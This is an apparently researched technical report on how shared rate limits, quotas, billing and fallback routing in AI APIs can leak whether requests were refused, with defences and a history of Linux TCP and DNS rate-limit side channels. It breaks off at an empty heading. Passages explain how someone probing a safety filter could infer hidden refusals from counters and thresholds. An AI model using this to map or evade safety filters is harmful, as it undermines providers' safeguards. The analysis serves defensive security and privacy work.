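# Information leakage from shared throttling and refusal signals in AI services, and defences against it

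## Which signals AI services share, and what they can reveal

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their language models over the internet. A customer's program sends a request to an API (application programming interface, the point at which one program calls another), and the service sends back a reply. The service also counts requests and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), records refusals and failures, and slows down or blocks anyone who goes over a limit. It often keeps one count for many people, because the customer is a company whose staff, programs and end users share one allowance.

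If the outcome of one person's request changes a shared count, a second person who can watch that count learns something about a request and a reply that they never saw. Security researchers call this a *side channel*, an observable effect that reveals information the service was not meant to disclose.

Suppose, for example, that an office printer displays how many pages remain in the office's monthly allowance, and deducts pages only for jobs that print successfully. Ann reads 400 on the display, sees Ben send a twenty-page document, and looks again. If the display now shows 380, Ben's job went through. If it still shows 400, the job failed. The *scope* of a counter is the set of sessions, users or organisations that share it, in this case the office. If several firms in the building use the printer through separate accounts, each firm is a *tenant*, meaning a customer with its own credentials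 on a service that other customers also use. Giving each tenant a separate allowance stops Ann from learning about other firms' jobs, but she can still learn about Ben's because they share an allowance.

### The path of a request

When a company runs several applications on one account with an AI provider and one of them sends a request, the service first authenticates it by checking the key that came with it and looking up the account. This step determines which counters the request will affect, and the result is sometimes visible. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the documentation for customers of its Claude models, lists a response header (a labelled line of metadata sent with the reply) that names the key's workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation.

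The service next checks the request against the rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens in a given period. If the request would exceed the cap, the service returns HTTP error 429, often with a "retry-after" header giving the number of seconds to wait. Otherwise, the service lowers the remaining quota, leaving less for every other application in the same scope.

A safety filter, which is a classifier or rule that decides whether the service will allow a request or reply, then checks the input. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when the filter declines, the sender receives a normal successful response rather than an error, with a refusal marker and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this marker from two other forms of refusal: a 400 error for input that fails validation, and ordinary text in which the model itself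 declines. Only the sender sees any of these directly, but a request that the classifier refuses still counts against the organisation's rate limits, where colleagues can see its effect.

The customer may also have switched on *fallback*, which retries a refused request on another Claude model. The reply then names the model that answered, and each attempt counts against the limits of the model that ran it, so one refusal can change two counters. For about an hour, Anthropic also stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the start of the conversation together with the model that served it, and sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. This record applies across the organisation, so on a literal reading, a colleague who sent exactly the same conversation within the hour could also be sent to the fallback model and infer an earlier refusal. The colleague would already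 need the full text, and Anthropic describes this as a routing rule and reports no leak.

Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. It does not count input that it reads from a stored copy of an earlier prompt, a practice called prompt caching, which creates its own timing signal. A filter on the output can still stop the reply partway, in which case the customer pays for the input and any output that had already arrived. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may instead delay streaming to a user who might be violating its policies while it runs additional checks. The user receives no tokens if the checks fail, and even if they pass, the delay may be enough to tell the user that OpenAI is checking them more closely.

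Billing openly depends on the outcome of a request. Anthropic doesn't charge for a refusal that arrives before any output, except in three categories: biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning. It charges for those to deter people from attacking its safeguards in bulk, and it chose them because it measured few false positives there as of September 2026. Anyone who can read an organisation's bill can therefore see a trace of some refusals but not others. The monthly spending cap is a cruder signal. When an organisation reaches its cap, which is $500 in Anthropic's Start tier, its requests return error 429 and a message giving the reason, until the next month or until someone obtains a higher limit.

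Abuse monitoring works over days or weeks and affects the account itself. OpenAI sends warnings when an account's activity may conflict with its policies, though it says a warning does not by itself mean suspension. Its API also lets customers retrieve a project's safety alerts, each with a time, an error type and the identifier of the request behind it. Past activity can affect later requests. Anthropic says its work on reducing mistaken blocks includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", so on a shared account, one person's history could affect what happens to another person's request. OpenAI may also temporarily cut off a whole organisation that has not given its end users separate identifiers.

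### The token bucket

Anthropic runs its rate limits as *token buckets*. The tokens in the name are credits and have nothing to do with word fragments. A bucket holds credits up to a cap B and refills at a steady rate of r credits per second. If the level was b at time t₀ and nobody has sent anything since, the level at time t is

b(t) = min(B, b + r(t − t₀)).

A request that needs c credits goes through if the level is at least c, and the level then drops by c. Otherwise the service rejects it, and the bucket will hold enough credits after (c − b)/r seconds, where b is now the current level. If the service returns that figure as the retry time, it reveals the bucket's level.

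For example, Ann's and Ben's programs might share a bucket that holds 60 credits, gains one each second and loses one with every request. The bucket is full when Ben's program sends 20 requests at once, leaving 40 credits. Five seconds later, the level is 45. Ann's program then sends one request and reads 44 credits remaining, instead of the 59 it would have read if Ben's had been idle. Ann can infer from the gap of 15 that somebody else has been active, but not when, because 20 requests five seconds ago and 15 just now would leave the same level. After another sixteen seconds without requests, the bucket is full and she can no longer detect Ben's activity.

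At commercial limits, the evidence can disappear much faster. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows an organisation to send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2,000,000 uncached input tokens a minute. If the bucket can hold that full limit, it refills at about 67 requests and 33,000 tokens a second. A single request to a full bucket then reduces the remaining request allowance for 15 milliseconds, and a 10,000-token prompt reduces the remaining token allowance for about 0.3 seconds.

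On a busy account, the bucket can stay below its cap for a long time. The credits used by one request stay missing until the bucket would have filled without that request, so the request's trace can last a long time too, but it mixes with the traces of everyone else's requests. An observer therefore has plenty of time to take a reading, but the reading is less clear than on a quiet account, where the trace disappears quickly.

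### What providers document

Anthropic sets rate limits for each organisation. Most current models have separate limits, while some groups of older models share a combined limit. An administrator can give a workspace a lower limit, but the organisation's limit always applies too. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and anything the capped workspace leaves unused. The cap therefore limits how much one workspace can take from the others, but its use can still affect how much is left for them.

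Anthropic's response headers report the limit, the amount remaining and when the bucket will be full, separately for requests, input tokens and output tokens. Anthropic rounds the remaining tokens to the nearest thousand, but doesn't describe any rounding for remaining requests.

Error messages can be more informative than the headers. Anthropic also applies a *ramp limit*, which caps how quickly an organisation's use of a model can grow. The ramp limit equals the organisation's highest recent per-minute usage plus a fixed step, and the error message usually includes both numbers. Subtracting the step from the limit gives the organisation's recent peak, unless the limit is at its minimum or maximum. Someone whose own program has been idle all morning could therefore learn how heavily colleagues have been using the model.

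OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with limits set for organisations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. OpenAI's headers also give the remaining requests and tokens, and the sample value for tokens is 149,984, which suggests no rounding. Unsuccessful requests count towards the per-minute limit. OpenAI can also reject traffic that grows too fast, with a "slow_down" error, even when the customer is within its ordinary limits.

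Anthropic and OpenAI count output towards quotas differently, which affects what can leak. Anthropic counts the tokens that the model generates, so the length of the reply changes the shared count. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum reply length that the customer asked for and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. Both numbers come from the request, so under that rule a long answer and a short one use the same amount of quota.

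Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several developers, reserves part of the quota for each request and then refunds any excess. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum reply of 32,000. Bedrock first deducts 36,000 tokens from the quota. The model then writes only 1,000 tokens, each of which counts five times, so the final charge is 4,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 9,000, and Bedrock refunds 27,000. A shorter reply would have brought a larger refund, and anyone who can see the quota before and after the refund can work out its size.

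Google also applies the limits on its Gemini models to a project as a whole, however many keys the project has. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers its Firebase platform for building apps, adds that all the applications and IP addresses using a project share its limit.

None of these quotas spans two unrelated customers. Strangers who share a quota are more likely to be end users of a single customer's product, thousands of whom may share one organisation account. They normally never see the headers, which go to the product's server. They see only what the product passes on, perhaps a slow answer or a request to try again later. Some signals do cross between customers. OpenAI returns error 503 when a model is overloaded, but because this reflects all customers' combined demand, it reveals very little about any one request.

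### Two secrets

A shared signal can give away two quite different things, and a defence that protects one may leave the other exposed.

One thing these signals can reveal is the outcome of another person's request, meaning whether the service accepted it, refused it or rejected it for some other reason. This is a privacy problem because a refusal in the category "bio" reveals something about what a colleague was asking, and the colleague may have had good reasons for asking it. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, proposes a common format for quota headers and recognises part of the problem. It lets each service decide whether failed requests use up quota, but warns that if error responses count, a malicious client could probe the service for information about another user's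 traffic. OpenAI's rule on unsuccessful requests appears to make them count in this way within an organisation.

Whether Ben sent a request is less sensitive than whether the service refused it, though. A counter that drops by one for every request, regardless of outcome, reveals only that he sent one.

The other secret, which matters for filter security, is the outcome of the observer's own request when the service has tried to hide it. A *probe* is a request sent to learn from how the service reacts, and a person looking for the edge of a safety filter wants to know which probes the filter caught. On Anthropic's API, a side channel usually adds nothing, because the response states the refusal and often its category. But a company that builds a chatbot on the API may replace every refusal with the same bland sentence, and may use that sentence for technical failures too. A service may also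 switch models without telling the user. OpenAI came close to this when it began rerouting flagged requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice at that point, and its other clients would follow within days.

An observer trying to learn a colleague's outcome must share a scope with that colleague and cannot choose when the colleague's request arrives. Users trying to learn their own hidden outcomes choose the request and its timing, and can repeat the test if the limits permit. Giving each user a private counter removes the first leak but not the second, because a user probing the filter can still read their own counter.

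Private counters also make some abuse harder to detect. In a *Sybil attack*, a person spreads activity over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious, much as Ann might collect ten printing cards to stay under the limit on each. A service that keeps an entirely separate record for every account will miss this. Pooling records across accounts gives the service a better chance of catching the attack, but it also creates the shared state that can leak.

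To compare leaks and defences one needs a measure of how much the observer gains. This account uses *advantage*, the observer's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

advantage = P(guess "refused" | refused) − P(guess "refused" | not refused).

An advantage of zero means that the observer does no better than guessing, and an advantage of one means certainty. If Ann guesses "failed" for 90% of the print jobs that failed and 20% of those that did not, her advantage is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When the two outcomes are equally likely, her chance of guessing correctly is (1 + advantage)/2, or 85%. Accuracy alone is misleading when refusals are rare, as they often are. If a filter refuses one request in a thousand, an observer who always guesses "accepted" is right 99.9% of the time but has an advantage of zero.

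## How a shared counter reveals the outcome of a request

A counter in an AI service leaks the outcome of a request when the outcome changes what the service writes to the counter, an observer shares that counter, and the observer can read its effect.

Removing any one of these conditions closes the channel. If the printer deducted twenty pages whether or not the job succeeded, the display would fall to 380 either way. If Ben had his own allowance, his job would not affect Ann's. Covering the display removes only part of the third condition, because the printer still stops when the allowance runs out. Ann could print single pages until it stopped and work out how many had been left.

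A counter leaks information only if the probabilities of its readings depend on whether the service refused the request. The largest advantage that any guessing rule can achieve from one reading equals the *total variation distance* between the probabilities when the service refused the request and those when it did not. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible reading. It equals one if no reading can occur under both outcomes.

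### From a known state to a reading

An observer needs to know the counter's state before the hidden event, and then needs to read the counter before the evidence disappears.

An observer can easily find the counter in a known state. A token bucket that nobody uses fills to its cap and stays there, so its level once full doesn't depend on earlier requests. A counter that resets at fixed times is in a known state at every reset. If the service reports the remaining quota in its response headers, the observer can read it there.

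The hidden event happens next. If it is a colleague's request, the observer has to read the counter often enough to get one reading just before it and another just after.

Finally, the observer reads the counter, which takes one request if the service reports the remaining allowance in response headers. Otherwise, the observer can send requests until the service rejects one and count the successes, but this uses up the allowance for everyone who shares the counter, and colleagues are likely to notice the errors.

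A simple equation describes the cycle if we leave refilling aside for the moment:

R = C − aX − B

Here R is the credit the observer finds, and C is the starting credit minus anything the observer has spent. X is 1 if the hidden event spent credit and 0 if it did not, a is the amount it would spend, and B is the amount other users spent in the meantime. The observer knows C and sees R, and wants to infer X.

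Suppose that a service allows 100 requests a second, resets its count each second, and has no other users. X, the number of credits the hidden event spends, is either 0 or 1. After the event, the observer sends 100 requests within the same second. If all 100 succeed, X was 0, and if only 99 succeed, X was 1. The two outcomes never produce the same reading, so a single cycle gives an advantage of one. In *Off-Path TCP Exploits*, Cao, Qian and colleagues described this same difference between 99 and 100 in a limit shared by all of a Linux machine's internet connections.

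### When other people use the counter too

On a busy account, B varies from one cycle to the next, and anyone could have used a missing credit. The observer can still recover X by repeating the cycle and averaging the results, if the hidden event has the same outcome each time.

Let σ be the standard deviation of B, so that σ measures how far other people's spending typically strays from its average. Assume the observer already knows that average from watching the account. After n independent cycles, the random part of the observer's average reading has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The average shortfall beyond the baseline should be close to a if the event spent credit and close to 0 if it did not, so a/2 is the sensible cut-off.

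The observer makes a mistake when the noise carries the average across the cut-off. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time. An error rate of 5% each way therefore requires a/2 = 1.645σ/√n, which gives

n = (2 × 1.645)² σ²/a² ≈ 10.8σ²/a².

With σ = 10, the observer needs about 1,080 repeats to reach an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 if the event uses one credit, and about 11 if it uses ten. A single cycle gives an advantage of about 0.04 with one credit and 0.38 with ten.

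σ would be about 10 if other users independently sent about 100 requests per cycle, each using one credit, because the standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average. Only the traffic between the known state and the reading matters, not the account's total for the day. If the observer could shorten the cycle a hundredfold, an average of one other request would fall inside it, σ would drop to 1, and the formula would give about 11 repeats even for a single credit. That figure is rough because the normal distribution fits such small counts poorly.

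The formula often underestimates how many cycles an observer needs. An observer who doesn't know the baseline has to measure it with control cycles in which no hidden event takes place. Comparing the two noisy averages takes about 2,160 cycles of each kind, or 4,320 in total, which is four times the 1,080 needed when the baseline is known. Real traffic also comes in bursts, so busy cycles tend to follow one another. If neighbouring cycles have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the observer needs about three times as many cycles.

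Repeating a request is an option mainly for people testing their own probes, and only if the filter decides consistently. A colleague usually sends a request once. On an account this busy, someone watching for that request has an advantage of 0.04, so they guess its outcome correctly 52% of the time when the two outcomes are equally likely.

### How long the trace lasts

Refilling limits how long a request can be detected from the counter. If a request takes *a* credits from a full bucket that regains *r* credits a second, its trace disappears after *a*/*r* seconds. For example, if the bucket counts the tokens in each reply and regains 100 tokens a second, a 600-token reply can be detected for six seconds.

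The trace also shrinks before it disappears. Three seconds after the 600-token reply, only 300 tokens are missing. The number of repeats needed is proportional to 1/a², so an observer who reads the counter then needs four times as many as one who reads it immediately.

If the bucket is already D credits short of full when the hidden event occurs, the trace lasts (D + a)/r seconds. It stays at full size until the bucket would otherwise have filled, and then shrinks. With the same 600-token reply and a bucket that is 3,000 tokens short, the trace lasts 36 seconds instead of six. An observer can preserve the trace by sending steady requests that keep the bucket below its cap, but these requests leave an obvious pattern in the service's logs.

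How long a request affects a shared counter depends on how the counter works. If the counter resets every second, a request counts only until the next reset, so one made early in the second affects it for much longer than one made near the end. Anthropic's ramp limit depends on the organisation's highest recent minute of usage, so a hidden request can affect it for longer, but only if the request fell in that peak minute. Anthropic says the limit rises with "successful usage" but doesn't explain whether this includes refusals, which are technically returned as successful responses.

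A prepaid balance refills automatically only if the customer sets that up, so the trace of a charge lasts until the next payment and may remain in the billing records after that. The difficulty for an observer is the delay, during which every other charge adds to B. According to Google's *Billing*, which covers its Gemini API, Google usually deducts costs from the balance within minutes, but its graphs of total cost can take up to 24 hours to update.

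### Which outcomes the counter charges

So far, X has meant only that the hidden event used credit. What the observer learns about the safety filter depends on which outcomes use credit. The table shows how much credit four simple counters deduct.

| The counter charges for | No request | Accepted request | Refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptances only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
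| Refusals only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens produced | 0 | Length of the reply | 0, or the length of a partial reply |

Counting every request equally, whether it is accepted or refused, is a defence because the counter then doesn't reveal the outcome. A counter that counts only accepted requests reveals a refusal only to someone who already knows that a request was made, because the count stays the same whether a request is refused or none is made.

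A counter that records only refusals is much more revealing. The observer doesn't need to know that a request took place, and ordinary traffic no longer hides anything because accepted requests don't change the count. Suppose the filter refuses one in a thousand requests on the account where other people send about 100 per cycle. The average number of other refusals per cycle is then 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. An observer who guesses "refused" whenever the count changes catches every real refusal and is wrong 9.5% of the time otherwise, which gives an advantage of about 0.9 from a single cycle. Reaching the same advantage with the acceptance counter took 1,080 cycles.

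If the counter measures tokens, *a* varies with the length of the reply. If other people's replies average 500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 500, a hundred of them give σ ≈ 7,070. Telling a typical 500-token reply from a refusal then takes about 2,160 cycles, twice as many as on the acceptance counter, while a 5,000-token reply takes about 22. A token counter is also poor at detecting refusals that the model writes as ordinary text, because a two-sentence refusal adds as much to the counter as any other two-sentence answer.

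AI companies apply a mixture of these rules to quotas and bills, and the rules can change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic did not bill refusals that arrived before any output or count them against its rate limits. Only accepted requests reduced the quota, so a colleague who knew that a request had been sent could have checked whether the quota had fallen to infer whether the request was refused. By September, Anthropic was counting these refusals against the limits, so the remaining-requests figure now falls by one whether or not the filter refuses the request.

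Under the new rule, refused and answered requests still differ in output tokens, because a request refused before any output uses none. This difference is very hard to see on a quiet account. Anthropic's standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 starts at 400,000 output tokens a minute. If the bucket can hold the full limit, it regains about 6,700 tokens a second, far faster than a model writing, for example, 100 tokens a second can drain it. The level therefore stays close to the cap, and rounding to the nearest thousand hides any dip. The deductions add up only while other people's traffic keeps the bucket below its cap, and that traffic also adds noise that obscures them.

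Fallback creates a clearer signal, because the retry uses some of the second model's quota. If nobody in the organisation uses that model for anything else, its remaining quota drops only when a request is refused.

OpenAI's quota treats outcomes almost equally, since unsuccessful requests count and the number of tokens counted depends on the request instead of the reply. Its rate limit guide doesn't state whether the company bills for a request that a safety filter stops. Google counts a request that fails with a 400 or 500 error against the quota but doesn't charge for its tokens, so only the bill depends on the outcome. Google's explanation of that rule doesn't mention prompts blocked by a safety filter. On its Agent Platform, Google charges only for requests that return code 200, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Whether it charges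 for a blocked prompt there therefore depends on the code returned, and a refusal doesn't always return an error, since Anthropic's refusals return 200.

Some companies charge for the work done on a request. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that if one of these filters blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the filter's evaluation but not for the model. A model charge on the bill therefore shows that the filter accepted the prompt. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also charges for work done, but its bills include filtered requests. A 2024 version of its *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service* says that the customer pays for any request the service processed, including one that the content filter stopped with a 400 error, but not for one that the rate limiter rejected with a 429. This makes filtered requests harder to tell from accepted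 ones on the bill, but easier to tell from rate-limited ones.

xAI, which sells access to the Grok models, comes nearest to charging only for refusals. xAI's *Pricing* lists a fee of $0.05 for each request in its Responses API that breaks the usage guidelines and that its system catches before the model generates anything. An accepted request to Grok 4.7 with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply costs half a cent, so the fee is ten times the size of an ordinary charge. xAI counts all the tokens that a request consumes against a team's rate limit, but doesn't state whether a refused request uses up quota.

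A rate-limit counter and a bill can reveal more together than either does alone, because they follow different rules. Under Anthropic's current rules, a "cyber" refusal before any output counts against the rate limit but is not billed, a "bio" refusal is billed for input tokens only, and an accepted request is billed for input and output tokens. Someone who could see both records for one request could tell these three outcomes apart. Daily totals for a shared account would make this harder, and technical failures could create similar gaps between the records.

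### How a threshold makes one credit visible

A limit can reveal a difference of one credit in a counter that nobody can read directly. Suppose a service does not publish the remaining quota, and the shared bucket would hold exactly one credit if the hidden event had spent nothing. The next request costs one credit, so it succeeds if X was 0 and returns error 429 if X was 1.

Hiding the number may therefore protect very little. Suppose that, on the earlier account where other people make about 100 requests per cycle, the observer can set the margin, meaning the credit left before the limit. The hidden credit decides whether the next request succeeds only when other people's spending brings the bucket exactly to the limit. With the best margin, that happens in about 4% of cycles, which gives an advantage of 0.04, the same as one exact reading of the counter. The two are equal because the best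 use of an exact reading was to compare it with a cut-off, and the success or refusal of the next request reveals the result of that comparison. The headers mainly save the observer from having to find the right margin by trial and error.

A threshold can also enlarge the trace that a hidden event leaves in the counter. Suppose a bucket holds 5,000 tokens and a colleague's request needs all of them. If nothing else has happened, the request succeeds and empties the bucket. If a hidden event has already used one token, the service rejects the request without deducting anything, and 4,999 tokens remain. Rounding the published figure to the nearest thousand would have hidden the original one-token difference, but it cannot hide a difference of 4,999.

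A penalty keeps a refusal detectable for longer. If a service suspends an account for an hour after its fifth refusal in a day, the account looks the same from outside after three refusals as after four, but the suspension reveals the fifth to everyone on the account, even if the reply itself was bland and went to only one person.

When a limit is small, the counter is always close to its threshold. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. Under that rule, any request can cause a colleague's request to fail if the colleague sends it within the next second. Because the rule applies to both accepted and refused requests, the error reveals that somebody sent a request, but not whether the filter accepted it.

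The threshold on prepaid credit applies even more widely. When the balance on a Google billing account reaches zero, every key in every linked project stops working at the same time, and requests return error 402. Google notes that the balance can go negative before the service stops, because deductions lag behind usage. The error therefore shows that the credit has run out, but doesn't identify the request that used it up.

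With Anthropic's fallback, the threshold is the second model's rate limit, and retries after refusals count towards it. If earlier retries have used up the limit, the service skips the next retry and returns the refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic advises customers to set the second model's limits high enough for the number of refusals they expect. If an organisation uses the second model only for fallback, a member who normally gets an answer from it but suddenly gets a refusal naming a model to try can infer that the service has recently refused many other requests.

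## What happened when internet protocols shared a rate limit

The best-documented leaks through a shared rate limit were in Linux, the operating system that runs many of the internet's servers. Two of its rate limits each applied to a whole machine. Outsiders could use them to learn how the machine had treated a packet (a unit of data sent over a network), even though the reply went to somebody else. Linux developers repaired both limits in stages between 2016 and 2024. They discuss their changes in public emails, so anyone can check what each repair removed and what it left.

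### One limit for every TCP connection

Web pages, remote logins and many other services use TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which lets two computers exchange a continuous stream of data. TCP numbers each byte of the stream, and a computer ignores data whose number is far from the one it expects. An outsider who wants to interfere with the connection therefore has to guess an acceptable number from about four billion possibilities.

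Some internet providers let customers send packets with a forged sender's address. Ann could send a server a packet with Ben's address on it, but any reply would go to Ben. An internet standard called RFC 5961 relies on this. When a server receives a suspicious packet, it sends the apparent sender a short reply, called a *challenge ACK*, to request confirmation. Ben's computer can answer the challenge properly, but Ann never sees it.

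The standard also recommended a cap on these replies to save processing time and bandwidth. In 2012, Linux introduced a default cap of 100 a second for the whole machine, and Cao and colleagues showed that it undid the protection. If Ann's forged packet matched Ben's connection, the server sent him a challenge ACK and had only 99 left for the rest of that second. Ann could then trigger as many challenge ACKs as possible on her own connection to the server and count them, and receiving 99 instead of 100 indicated a match. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2016-5696.

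Three kinds of suspicious packet trigger a challenge ACK, and each let an attacker learn a different fact: whether Ben had a connection to the server, which byte number the server expected from him next, and which of its own bytes it expected him to acknowledge. An attacker who knew all three could cut the connection or, if it was unencrypted, insert false data into it.

The search was fast because Ann could test thousands of guesses in one second. If she still received 100 replies, all of those guesses were wrong. Every packet in a test had to arrive before the server reset its count, but she could use the limit to match her timing to the server's clock. If she received more than 100 replies in what she took to be one second, her second overlapped two of the server's, and she could adjust.

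Cao and colleagues measured how often they could cut connections they had set up themselves. Some were remote logins over the SSH protocol, and others ran between relays in Tor, a network that hides users' identities by passing their traffic through several computers.

| Connection | Successful attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SSH logins to eight Amazon servers | 77 of 80 | 44.3 seconds |
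| Tor, mostly idle, 24 relays | 88.8% | 51.1 seconds |
| Tor, during web browsing, five relays | 42 of 50 | 55.3 seconds |
| Tor, during file downloads, five relays | 35 of 50 | 66.5 seconds |

The paper reports a 97% success rate for SSH and, for the two busy Tor tests combined, a 77% success rate and an average time of 60.9 seconds. The SSH times exclude the initial clock adjustment, which took about seven seconds. The researchers first tried 40 relays, but the 88.8% figure excludes 16 that did not appear vulnerable, perhaps because firewalls dropped the forged packets.

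The busy connections were harder to cut because their byte numbers kept increasing during the search. Other people's traffic added very little noise to the count because ordinary packets rarely trigger a challenge ACK. Similarly, accepted requests don't change a counter that records only refusals.

Lost packets caused more trouble, because a reply lost on the way to Ann looked the same as a reply sent to Ben. The researchers repeated any test that seemed to show a correct guess. In later rounds, they chose the number of copies of each guess so that only an odd number of replies could be valid. An even number meant that the network had lost packets, so they ran the round again.

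Linux had already introduced a separate limit of one challenge ACK every half-second for each connection in April 2015. This did not separate Ann from Ben, for two reasons. First, the limit did not apply to most packets that carried data, because the developers had designed it to stop accidental loops between two computers and thought data packets were unlikely to cause them. Second, when the separate limit allowed a reply, the server still deducted that reply from the shared 100. Cao and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the leak remained.

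### The repairs of July 2016

Cao and colleagues proposed replacing the shared count with a separate one for each connection. But this would put no limit on the total number of challenge ACKs that a machine with many connections could send. For anyone worried about that, they suggested keeping the shared limit and adding random noise to it.

The Linux developers first tried adding noise to the limit. *Identification and Mitigation of Information Leakage Caused by Side Channel Vulnerabilities in Network Stack*, a doctoral thesis (Cao, 2019), describes two early drafts that chose a new limit between 68 and 131 each second. A correct guess used one credit, so the observer would receive 67 to 130 replies instead of 68 to 131. Most counts fitted both cases, so a single test gave the observer an advantage of only 1/64.

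But Ann could send the same guess 64 times within the second. If it was correct, the server would send Ben 64 challenge ACKs and leave between 4 and 67 for Ann. That range doesn't overlap with the 68 to 131 she would receive if it was wrong, so her advantage rose to one. Cao estimated that the whole attack would take about 30 minutes.

A third draft, on 8 July, raised the limit to 1,000 and varied the length of the counting period between half a second and one and a half seconds. This hid when the count would reset, but the count itself was still exact. A short burst of packets usually fell within one period, so the observer again received either exactly 1,000 replies or fewer.

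Eric Dumazet, who works on Linux networking at Google, posted the first public repair two days later (Dumazet 2016, *tcp*). It kept the higher limit of 1,000 but randomised the count instead of the period, so that each second's limit fell between 500 and 1,499. Cao replied the same day that someone with enough bandwidth could still defeat it by sending 1,500 copies of a guess. The copies would use up the whole allowance if the guess was correct, but leave at least 500 replies for the observer if it was wrong.

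Dumazet answered that Linux needed some limit. Before 2012, faulty firewalls had set off storms of acknowledgements between computers, which he called "a serious problem for real servers". He considered the attack a small nuisance by comparison, since it took thousands of packets, most connections lasted less than a minute, and encryption made it harder to insert false data. He still suggested relying on the separate limits and setting the shared one to 2³¹, so high that it would never apply.

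On 14 July, the developers released a second repair, which extended the separate limit to all challenge ACKs, including those that data packets trigger. Baron (2016), in *tcp*, explained that a single connection could then no longer use up the shared quota. The server would send Ben at most two challenge ACKs a second, however many forged packets Ann sent in his name. Because the shared limit can take 1,000 different values, a difference of two credits gives Ann an advantage of 0.002 from one second's reading.

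The two repairs worked because they were used together. The separate limit alone would not have been enough, because one missing credit in an exact shared count would still have revealed a correct guess. Without an effective separate limit, Ann could have sent enough copies to overwhelm the noise in a random count. Fixed-size noise protects a shared counter only if something also limits how much one hidden event can change the count.

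Cao's thesis says that the second repair eliminated the shared count, but the code in Baron's message still checks it. Baron describes the change as a step towards removing the limit "at some point".

### A search for other leaks

People had found most TCP side channels by reading code and experimenting, so the last part of Cao's thesis describes a program that looks for them automatically. It tests for *noninterference*, the requirement that nothing an observer sees depends on the secret. For TCP, this means a change in Ben's connection must not affect what Ann sees on hers.

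The program builds a self-contained model of the operating system's TCP code and sets up versions with different secrets, such as different states of Ben's connection. It sends each version the same packets, some from Ann and some that she has forged in Ben's name, and checks whether Ann would receive different replies. This is a form of *model checking*, in which a computer works through a system's possible states instead of testing a few examples. Because the number of states grows very quickly, the program limits how many packets it tries in a sequence and scales down parts of the model.

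It found 15 side channels in the operating systems Linux and FreeBSD, 12 of them new. One used a counter of connection resets in FreeBSD. Others used Linux's queue of half-open connections and its record of how much memory TCP was using. Any finite resource that strangers share, not just a rate limit, can reveal what one of them has done if using it up changes how the system treats the others.

The search covered only short sequences of TCP packets, so it could not rule out leaks elsewhere in the system. A year after the thesis appeared, researchers described a very similar fault in another part of Linux.

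### The same fault in error messages

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as bank.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A *resolver* looks up names for many people and stores the answers. Anyone who gets a false answer into that store can send all those people to the wrong machine.

A resolver makes forgery harder by sending each query from a random port (a numbered channel on the computer) and adding a random identifier. Each has 65,536 possible values, so a forger has to guess one combination out of about 4.3 billion before the real answer arrives, which usually takes less than a second. A forger who can find the port first needs at most about 131,000 guesses, 65,536 for the port and then 65,536 for the identifier.

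An attack called SAD DNS found the port through Linux's rate limit on error messages. A computer normally answers a packet sent to a closed port with a "port unreachable" error over ICMP (Internet Control Message Protocol), but sends no error if the port is open. Linux limited these errors with a token bucket that was shared by every address on the internet, held 50 credits and refilled at 1,000 a second. APNIC's *Modern OSes are prone to side-channel-based DNS cache poisoning attacks* (2021), by the attack's lead researcher, Keyu Man, explains how this shared limit revealed an open port.

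Ann sends 50 packets to 50 different ports on the resolver, forged to look as if they came from the server whose answer the resolver is waiting for. If all the ports are closed, the resolver sends 50 errors to that server, which empties the bucket. If one port is open, one credit remains. Ann then sends a packet from her own address to a port she knows is closed. If she gets an error back, the bucket still had a credit, so one of the 50 ports must be open.

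*DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (Man, Qian and colleagues, 2021) reported that 34% of the open resolvers tested were vulnerable, as were 12 of 14 well-known public DNS services. The shared limit made 28% of the open resolvers vulnerable, and the researchers could find the ports on the other 6% without it. Most of the resolvers that weren't vulnerable sent no ICMP errors for an attacker to count.

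The researchers then tried the attack on a working resolver that handled 70 million queries a day, using target names on servers they controlled. They succeeded in all five attempts, with a time of 15 minutes. On a commercial resolver, a single attempt succeeded in 2.45 minutes. Cloudflare's *SAD DNS Explained* (2020) points out that a busy resolver constantly opens and closes ports for other queries, which misleads the attacker. In these tests, that noise was not enough to protect a large resolver.

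Linux also had a limit of one ICMP error a second for each destination address. All of Ann's forged packets seemed to come from the same server, so this limit should have slowed her to one port a second. But Linux checked the shared limit first, because looking up the record for a single address takes more work, and it deducted a credit before checking whether the destination's own limit blocked the error. According to the original SAD DNS paper, quoted by Dumazet (2024) in *icmp*, this order let an attacker test 1,000 ports a second.

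### The repairs from 2020 to 2024

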